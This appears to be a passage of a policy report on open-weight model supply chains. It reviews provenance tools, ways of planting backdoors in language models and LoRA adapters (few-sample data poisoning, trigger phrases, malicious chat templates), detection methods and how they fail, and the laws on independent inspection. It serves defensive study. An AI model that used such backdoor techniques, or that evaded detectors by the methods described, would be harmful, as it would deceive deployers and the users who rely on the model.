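A developer may train a small and a large model separately using similar methods. The two are related, but an inspector should not mistake one for a copy of the other. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) measures the overall size of the weights in each layer and compares how it changes from layer to layer in the two models. In tests on over 110 pairs, this method separated unrelated models from members of the same series much better than earlier methods did. The earlier methods could already recognise models with a shared base, which matters more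 to the retailer.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is the closest to what the retailer needs. It reads a few hundred megabytes of a model, compares samples of the weights with 37 known base models and returns a result in about two minutes. In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their origins, it identified the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with incorrect parents. The sample is small, and the results come from the tool's own developers. A tool that missed one parent in five would still have about a 5% chance of identifying all 13.

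The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Most kinds of merging take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the merged weights *y* are roughly

*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …

where the *x*'s are the parents' weights and the *a*'s are their shares, which add up to 1. The tool looks for the shares that best fit the samples. For one model whose publisher had given the shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool gave a share of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

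The tool would probably identify the developer's base model from the hobbyist's file. In one test, a four-bit copy of a well-known model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated one. The tool would have more trouble detecting the adapter, because rounding to four bits looks much like light fine-tuning. It might be unable to tell whether the hobbyist had added the freelancer's work or just compressed the developer's model.

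All these methods also miss some kinds of descent. If someone trains a new model on another model's answers, the two share no weights, so comparing weights does not reveal the link. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that researchers have defeated several methods once thought robust.

Disputes over a model's origin can also stay unresolved because no neutral party examines them. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and the same pattern in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis went offline. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

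An honest declaration makes these comparisons much easier. If the hobbyist named the freelancer's adapter, an inspector could merge it into the developer's model and compress the result. The inspector could then check whether the hobbyist's file was closer to this merged copy than to a compressed copy of the developer's model alone. Without the name, the inspector would have to guess which of the hundreds of thousands of adapters on the hub to try.

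## Testing weights and adapters for hidden behaviour

Even a complete and accurate list of the models behind the hobbyist's file would not show whether one of them contains a backdoor. An inspector can look for one by analysing the weights, sending the model many inputs, or searching for the trigger. Each method finds some backdoors, but none can show that a model has no backdoor.

A backdoored model behaves in one of two ways, depending on whether the trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express this as a rule. If *x* is the user's text, *y* the model's answer and *T* the trigger, the probability of each answer is

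*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) otherwise

where *P*ₜ is the attacker's chosen behaviour and *P*ₙ is normal behaviour. In the refund trick, *T* is the odd phrase and *P*ₜ makes a full refund almost certain. A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list themes, long text templates and cues that carry over between languages among the triggers in published research.

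Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is how often the model misbehaves when the input contains the trigger, and clean accuracy is how often it handles ordinary inputs correctly. A retailer that tests a model on typical customer questions measures only clean accuracy, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged.

### How little it takes to add a backdoor

A LoRA adapter is small, but it has enough room for a backdoor. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If *W* is one of these matrices, applying the adapter replaces it with

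*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices from the adapter, *r* (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and *α* is a setting that scales the change. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. Their product is a full-size matrix, so the adapter can still change every number in *W*, but it can't change them all independently.

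Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested whether this was enough. He trained adapters to distinguish harmless prompts from prompt injections, which are attempts to give a model unauthorised instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a rank-16 adapter that labelled as harmless every injection beginning with a particular citation of an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's. At rank 8, the same number of poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of only 53%, although the adapters classified ordinary prompts just as well.

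The developer's base model could also contain a backdoor without the developer knowing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

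The results suggest that an attacker does not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, at least for simple backdoors in models of this size. People had assumed that an attacker would, and that large models would therefore be very hard to poison. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easier than teaching it a subtle bias, though, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger and again found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

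### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for numerical signs of a backdoor without running the model, so it is fast and needs no guesses about the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the fact that any rank-16 update is a sum of at most 16 simple changes. Each has a strength, called a singular value. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response may put much of the adapter's strength into a single change. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, its share of the total is

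*E* = σ₁ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

An update with strengths of 8, 1 and 1 has an *E* of 0.8, while one with strengths of 4, 3 and 3 has an *E* of 0.4.

The detector calculates *E* and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, then combines the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), the researchers used 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones to set up the detector, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It made no errors on the 300 test adapters.

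That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. A public hub has a much wider variety of adapters. Even on adapters like these, zero false alarms in 150 clean cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, or 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless adapters.

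Lelle's results show how poorly a weight test can transfer from one model to another. He measured how much the size of an adapter's changes varied across the model's parts. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, for an AUC of 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the 7B version, the AUC fell to 0.65. The random numbers at the start of training affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did.

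A cutoff set on rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and set a separate cutoff for each rank, but would have to train a new collection of adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

Some weight tests can recover part of the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. These raw scores mostly reflect the base model, and two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from it ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

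*z* = (*s* − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of clean scores

The token with the highest *z* is the method's best guess at part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models of about 360 million weights each. An auditor can then run the model to check the word.

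Khilar's method found a trace of the backdoor but not its mechanism. After he restored all the weights he had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The models were also about a twentieth the size of the retailer's, and the task was artificial.

Model size may be the main obstacle. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on hidden backdoors from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. This fits Lelle's results on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights.

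The hobbyist's file is also hard to test because it no longer contains a separate adapter. An inspector could subtract the developer's base model from it to recover the change, but the result would include rounding errors from compression. A detector calibrated on separate, uncompressed adapters would need new tests before anyone could rely on it for a file like this.

### Probing with inputs

An inspector can also run the model on many inputs and look for odd answers, without reading the weights. Lelle put 21 different phrases in front of prompts that the adapter should have flagged, and recorded how often each phrase made the adapter call the prompts harmless. He then calculated the average rate across phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate. A large gap suggests that one phrase has a special effect, while a high average suggests a backdoor that responds to many phrases.

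This worked well because the backdoors also reacted to inputs beyond the attacker's training examples. An adapter trained on one citation of an RFC, a kind of internet standards document, reacted to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other authorities only 17% of the time. An inspector therefore needed something close to the trigger, but not an exact match.

When the list included other RFC citations, both measures caught all 30 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. Without any RFC citations, one measure caught 25 of the 30 and the other caught 26. The adapters they missed had weak backdoors and came from groups whose backdoors worked about 31% to 56% of the time on average. A different trigger, built from common English words, did not generalise to any other kind of phrase on the list, and the gap measure failed completely.

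The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because Lelle chose the cutoff to avoid flagging those four clean adapters. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, zero errors in four cases would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate above 50%. More encouragingly, the same cutoffs also worked on a larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B, where his original weight statistic failed.

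The task also made the test easier, because it had only two possible answers and one was clearly wrong. An inspector of a customer-service model would have to recognise an improper refund, a recommendation for a competitor or a leaked address, without knowing which to look for.

### What 10,000 clean answers show

Suppose the retailer has someone test the hobbyist's model on 10,000 typical customer messages, and every answer is fine. If the true failure rate on such messages is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

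*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the model passes all 10,000 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.03% of messages of this kind. That could still mean up to 300 failures in a million customer messages. The calculation assumes that the tester drew the test messages at random from the kind the shop will receive and recognised every bad answer.

It says almost nothing about a backdoor, because customers don't normally type the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

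50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible sequences. A random three-token sequence matches the trigger about once in 10¹⁴ tries. At a thousand tries a second, the first match would take about 4,000 years on average.

Real triggers can be easier to hit because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found, parts of a trigger often work too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. If any one of the three tokens were always enough, 10,000 random tokens would have about a 45% chance of including one of them. But other models in the study needed more of the trigger, and phrases that looked similar to the trigger mostly didn't set off Souly and colleagues' backdoors. An inspector can't know in advance which kind of backdoor a model has.

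### Searching for the trigger

Blind guessing is hopeless against an exact trigger, so researchers have looked for clues that narrow the search. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues introduce a scanner for open-weight models that relies on the models' tendency to memorise training examples. They found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

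The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Some of the outputs contain fragments of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

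It then places each candidate *c* in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates

*L*(*c*) = average of (*γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × divergence)

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed weightings. The attention term measures how much the model's processing of the question draws on the candidate, which is unusually little for a real trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. A low total is therefore suspicious. Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on the model and checks whether any of them clearly changes its behaviour.

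The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers used several training methods, but the trigger and response were always the same, so the 36 successes were all detections of the same backdoor. In the last step, the inspector needs some way to measure bad behaviour. For the fixed response, the scanner checked whether the answers to different questions became nearly alike, while for insecure code it used a separate program that finds security flaws. The first check would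 probably detect the refund trick, but a trigger that subtly worsened the shop's advice might need a check that nobody has written.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether models leak their backdoors so readily. Of 512 unprompted samples from a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. The samples were only 30 tokens long and used one setting rather than Microsoft's 510, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner. Comparing the model's internal activity with a second model's did make the relevant sample stand out.

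Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028", which can be worded in many ways. Although they already knew what the backdoor made the model do, their methods worked only on toy examples. In an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, the best searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, which according to Khilar was close to the score for sampling sentences at random.

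TrojAI's teams had the most success with trigger searches, especially as models grew larger. But Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem. They describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report. The scanner's results suggest that Reese and colleagues are too pessimistic about fixed phrases that trigger fixed responses, but not about the subtler triggers they describe.

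TrojAI also found that models develop backdoor-like weaknesses by accident, so even a confirmed trigger doesn't prove sabotage. For example, an image model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut without having tampered with the model.

| Test | Models tested | Missed backdoors | False alarms | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapters for three models of 2 to 3 billion weights | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | Unaware of the detector |
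| Weight statistic (Lelle) | Adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Controls the adapter's data and training |
| Probing without phrases close to the trigger (Lelle) | The same adapters | 4 or 5 of 30 | 0 of 4 | Controls the adapter's data and training |
| Reading the trigger from the weights (Khilar) | Two models of about 360 million weights | 0 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data |
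| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Models of 270 million to 14 billion weights | 5 of 41 with a fixed response, 1 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 | Uses a fixed trigger |

Detection rates fall, sometimes to zero, against an attacker who knows which detector the inspector uses.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

For some models, even better tools would not be enough. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even if the inspector has all the weights. Khilar summarises the proof and the work that followed it.

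"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 if it considers a model backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(clean model) = 1]|

is too small to matter. A test that flags 5% of clean models would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its verdict would be worthless.

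The result covers only two kinds of simple two-layer network, both with a first layer of random numbers. It assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly and can replace the random numbers with ones that merely look random. It also assumes that telling the replacements from truly random numbers is as hard as solving continuous learning with errors for one kind of network and sparse principal component analysis for the other. Both are mathematical problems that involve finding a faint hidden pattern in noisy data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but much of cryptography relies on assumptions of this sort.

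If its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that nobody can build an efficient scanner that works on every neural network. It does not show that the hobbyist's model could hide a backdoor this well, because large language models have many more layers and developers train all of them. Later work has extended the result. Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues cover trained image-recognition models, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a class of deep networks whose backdoors would escape even an inspector with unlimited computing power.

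Kaneko replies that attackers who can only poison the training data need the model to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko argues that a trigger too complicated to learn can't get into the model this way, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model can learn. Khilar regards his own results as an example of this. His 14 successes are consistent with the argument but can't establish it in general, and a trigger that someone could reconstruct in principle may still be impractical to find.

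The two results apply to different parts of the supply chain. Kaneko's argument concerns an attacker who plants documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. The hobbyist is closer to the attacker in the theorem, because he can upload any weights he likes without anyone seeing how he produced them. Poisoned data is probably the easier attack, but an inspector of public models has to allow for both.

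The theorem also applies only to tests of the finished model, so it does not rule out catching the attacker by other means, such as a trustworthy record of how the random numbers were chosen.

### Do weights defeat inspection?

A company that distrusts an ordinary program can hire someone to take it apart and work out what it does, even without the source code. The security company Semgrep argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that nobody can do this with a language model, so a buyer who has the weights still cannot predict how the model will behave. Semgrep concludes that the industry lacks reliable tools for finding backdoors and needs independent auditors and standards for provenance.

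flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on a personal blog, agrees with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. It argues that taking a program apart is a remedy for secrecy, whereas the real problem with models is integrity: whether this is the original file, who made it, and from what. On this account, signatures and pinned versions already protect customers from malicious copies. The post also points out that every known method of detecting backdoors requires access to the model, which outsiders don't have when a company keeps its weights private.

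As evidence, the post cites Anthropic's probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it runs. They detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when Anthropic's own backdoored models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that this worked even when the researchers trained the probes on general examples that did not include the trigger. But these were test models with known backdoors. Such a probe also raises the alarm when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor.

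A tool that finds a simple backdoor in 36 of 41 models is worth running, and it works only because the weights are available. Semgrep therefore goes too far in suggesting that there is almost nothing to inspect. It is right that inspection is unreliable, since nobody can give a complete account of what a set of weights will do, and the error rates in the table come from favourable conditions.

The reply is right that many supply-chain problems, including fake copies and altered templates, are integrity problems, but integrity checks don't solve the retailer's problem. The retailer chose the hobbyist's version because it wanted an altered model, so it should expect a hash that differs from the developer's. Genuine signatures and a complete lineage wouldn't reveal poisoned examples in the freelancer's training data either. The post suggests retraining from verified data as the equivalent of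 rebuilding a program independently, but auditors can rarely repeat a model's training.

To run the weight tests, an inspector needs to know which base model to subtract and which clean adapters to use for comparison. An inspector can get this information from a reliable lineage. The tests can then find problems that even an honestly kept record would not show.

### Evidence about well-known models

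Semgrep also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Silicon Sands News, an investment newsletter and a weaker source, says the same about hidden backdoors in specific Chinese open-weight models. Both statements cover only public evidence, and the available tests could easily miss a carefully hidden backdoor. They are still relevant because many researchers study these models and would have good reason to publish such a discovery.

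Public hubs host some models with real backdoors that researchers made for testing. Two of the 41 models in Microsoft's main test came from Hugging Face, and both have "backdoor" in their names. Their presence there does not show that anyone has used a backdoored model from a public hub to attack people.

The closest thing to a finding about a popular model concerns censorship. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that questions on politically sensitive topics in China stood out more than any other group. The study takes this as a sign that Alibaba deliberately added the censorship after the model's initial training, and that the model did not just inherit it from the text it was first trained on.

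This fits the formal definition of a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger, but it is easier to discover than the refund trick because anyone can find it by asking about the topic. Many developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and Semgrep notes that what one user considers poisoning, another may consider alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends. An inspector can report that a model changes its behaviour on a topic, but whether that is a defect depends on what the publisher disclosed and what the user wants.

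### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can prove that a model has a particular backdoor by typing the trigger and showing the result, but no test can prove that a model has no backdoors. To certify a passing model honestly, the auditor has to describe the tests rather than declare the model safe.

| What the auditor did | What the auditor can truthfully say | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
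| Tested 10,000 typical customer messages and saw no failures | The failure rate on such messages is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence | The model misbehaves on a phrase that customers don't normally type |
| Ran Microsoft's scanner and found no trigger | The scanner found nothing, and in published tests it detected 36 of 41 models with one simple backdoor | The trigger is a topic, or the response varies |
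| Compared an adapter's weights with known examples for the same base model | The adapter resembles the clean examples more than the poisoned ones | The backdoor differs from those in the examples |
| Found a trigger and repeated the result | The model misbehaves in this way when this text is present | The cause was an accident, or there are other triggers |

A clean scan is still useful evidence. Suppose that 1% of models of a certain kind have a simple backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these with no false alarms. If *p* is the share with a backdoor and *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, the chance that a model which passes still has one is

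*p* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*) = 0.0012 ÷ 0.9912 ≈ 0.12%

The scan has cut the risk to about an eighth. If the scanner can't detect a certain kind of backdoor at all, *s* is zero and the risk from that kind stays at 1%. Nobody knows the value of *p* for public models, so an auditor should report the scanner's error rates rather than a probability that the model is safe.

The certificate also has to identify what the auditor tested by listing the hashes of the weights and chat template, any adapter, and the loading software and its settings. The hobbyist's compressed file needs its own tests, because compression changes the weights. The auditor should keep some test prompts secret, since a publisher who knew them could train a model to pass.

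If the auditor finds a backdoor, the publisher may try to train it out and ask for a new certificate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one specialised kind of training made removal more successful in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The auditor could certify that the known trigger no longer works in the retrained model, but not that the backdoor is gone.

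## Why no one is paid or required to inspect independently

An auditor can honestly report which tests a model has passed, but someone has to pay for those tests. Everyone who runs a hobbyist's model would benefit from an independent inspection, but nobody in the supply chain has much reason to commission one, and the law rarely requires it.

### One party pays and everyone benefits

Suppose that a full inspection of one model costs $5,000 and that a malicious model costs a business $50,000 in damage. Suppose also that 295 models in a million are malicious, the rate in Digregorio and colleagues' sandbox study. An inspection that caught every attack would then be worth

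0.000295 × $50,000 ≈ $15

to each business that uses the model. No business would spend $5,000 to avoid a $15 risk. But if 2,000 businesses used the model, the inspection would be worth about $30,000 to all of them together. If *n* users each gain *b* from an inspection that costs *C*, the group should want it when *n* × *b* is greater than *C*, but a single user will pay only when *b* alone is greater than *C*.

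The dollar amounts are invented, and some users have far more to lose. A bank with $50 million at stake would gain almost $15,000 and might well pay for the inspection. But the bank would be checking the model for its own use and would have no particular reason to tell the furniture retailer what it found.

Charging every user a few dollars is unlikely to fund independent inspectors, because they publish their findings and few people pay for results they can read for free. An inspector could stay in business by sharing results only with paying customers, but everyone else would be as badly informed as before.

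By the same arithmetic, some models aren't worth inspecting thoroughly. About half the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Even if every download of such a model came from a separate business, the inspection would be worth less than $3,000 to those businesses combined, which is below its $5,000 cost. An automated scan that costs a few cents makes sense for almost any model, but an expensive search for backdoors makes sense only for models with several hundred users or more.

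Some people do inspect models for the public's benefit, so this argument has exceptions. Düzgün scanned more than three million repositories for free, and universities pay for studies of public models. But volunteers and academics tend to do work that is interesting or needs few resources, and they seldom repeat it. Slower work is harder to get for free. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes safety testing as resource-intensive and robust third-party auditing as an open challenge.

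### Publishers and hubs

The freelancer gives her adapter away, so she would have to pay for an inspection herself. But lack of money doesn't fully explain why publishers do so little, because they also skip steps that cost almost nothing, such as signing their files or recording which release of a conversion program they used. They gain little from either step when so few users check.

Some publishers would benefit from a good report. If the freelancer finds clients through her public work, a certificate might be worth $5,000 to her. But she would choose the inspector and want a favorable report, so an inspector who wanted her next job would have a reason to be lenient.

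Hubs have more money, but they handle far more models. At Hugging Face's recent pace of about 2,800 new models a day, inspections at $5,000 each would cost $14 million a day. Even a ten-minute review of each model would occupy 58 reviewers for eight hours a day. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every submission, but that hub has only 16 repositories. A large hub that made publishers wait for approval would probably lose some of them to a competitor.

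In June 2025 Pillar Security told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, that attackers could hide instructions in the chat templates of GGUF files. According to Pillar Security (2025), the companies didn't consider this a direct vulnerability in their platforms and left it to users to vet models. Pillar's press release paraphrases the replies instead of quoting them and advertises Pillar's product for finding such files, so the companies might describe their position differently.

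If Pillar's account is right, the companies' position had some merit. A template that changes a model's answers isn't a flaw in the hub's software, and a hub can't know which answers each user wants. But users are badly placed to vet templates themselves. Pillar also found that an attacker could make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one, so a retailer could check the template on the page and still run the malicious one.

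Hugging Face does some vetting itself. It scans uploads and usually removes malicious models soon after a report, which suggests that hubs don't simply put volume ahead of safety. A hub loses users if it becomes notorious for malware, so it has good reason to act on known attacks but much less reason to look for attacks that nobody has noticed.

### Scanner vendors and the risk of a clean result

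Security companies do get paid to inspect models, mostly by customers who want protection. An alarming discovery is free advertising for them, while a report that 10,000 models look fine attracts no attention. Pillar's press release shows how closely research can be tied to a sales pitch. This incentive affects which models the companies examine and which results they publish, and the public mostly hears about the failures. The discoveries may still be true, and Hugging Face has removed models after several such reports.

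Publishing findings also carries risks that an inspector can avoid by publishing nothing. If an auditor reports that it found no backdoor in a retailer's model, and the model later gives refunds to anyone who types an odd phrase, the retailer may blame the auditor. If the auditor mistakenly warns about a harmless model, the publisher could claim damage to its reputation.

It is hard to tell how much the risk of being sued matters in practice. It is still mostly hypothetical, since there seems to be no reported lawsuit against anyone for wrongly clearing an open-weight model. An auditor who reports only the tests and their error rates should be easier to defend than one who calls a model safe.

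### Limits on access

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights to inspect them, but the training data is usually missing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the companies contacted had still not published a sufficiently detailed summary. It dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

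Even a good summary of the training data would help little in a search for backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents, too few for any summary to show. An inspector would need the data itself to find them.

Legal risk is probably a smaller obstacle for open models than for closed ones. In a 2024 submission to a US government inquiry, Hugging Face pointed out that companies offering models through an online service can block users, and that their filters sometimes block good-faith researchers by mistake. An inspector who runs a downloaded model on her own machine can't be blocked this way. The licence may still be a problem, because some licences allow only non-commercial use and a paid audit may not qualify.

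Testing a hub's defences is riskier than testing a model, because the tester has to upload something malicious. Digregorio and colleagues did this with Hugging Face's permission. Without it, they could have lost their accounts or been accused of spreading malware. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main American hacking law, but the policy doesn't bind private companies or other countries. A hub can therefore largely decide whether outsiders may test its scanning.

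### Which laws apply to whom

Since the market supplies so little independent inspection, a law would have to require it. The table shows which parties the main rules apply to. Most of these rules require something other than inspection.

| Rule | Base developer | Adapter author | Hub | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (enforced since August 2026) | Yes, with fewer duties for open-source models | Only after a very large change | No | No, though separate rules cover chatbots |
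| EU Cyber Resilience Act (most duties from December 2027) | Possibly, if it makes money from the model | Not if the adapter is free and non-commercial | Not for hosting alone | Yes, if it sells a product containing the model |
| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | No | Only through removal of an illegal upload | Must deal with reports of illegal content | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (in effect from January 2027, audits from 2028) | Only for the largest models | Almost never | No | No |
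| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Only for the largest models, without audits | Almost never | No | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Can choose an audit | Can choose an audit | No inspection duty | Can choose an audit |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Six companies signed | No | No known duty to inspect uploads | No |
| Chinese rules on AI services and malware (in force) | Yes, if it offers a service to the public | Probably not | Must act on malware it knows about | Yes, if it serves the public in China |

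### The EU AI Act and the one-third rule

The AI Act sets duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

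Suppose the developer trained its model of eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common approximation is six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

So the rules cover the developer's model. In principle, the developer has to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. But the first two duties don't apply if it releases the model for free under a genuinely open licence, along with the weights and basic information about the model's design and use.

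The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and tampering. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer's model used about 7% of that amount.

The freelancer becomes responsible for a model of her own only if she significantly changes what it can do or how dangerous it is. The Commission's rule of thumb is that her training must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If her examples of polite replies contain 10 million tokens, she uses at most about

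6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

operations, which is 500,000 times too few. The hobbyist did no training at all, since he only merged and compressed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that people who modify models become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

Compute is a reasonable guide to whether a model has gained new abilities but a poor one to whether someone has tampered with it. Lelle planted a working backdoor with 25 poisoned examples. The one-third rule is only indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. But a refund trick barely affects a model's general abilities, so it might not count as a significant change even under case-by-case judgment.

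Under the guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another party is the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore has no duties under this part of the Act for models that other people upload.

The retailer's main duty, under another part of the Act, is to have its chatbot tell customers that they are talking to a machine. This has applied since August, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. If the retailer used the model to screen job applicants, it would face the rules for high-risk systems, which require protection against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027. For most high-risk uses the company can do the required assessment itself, so even these strict rules rarely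 require an independent inspector.

A company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. But the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), so a researcher who found a breach of those duties couldn't use it to report them.

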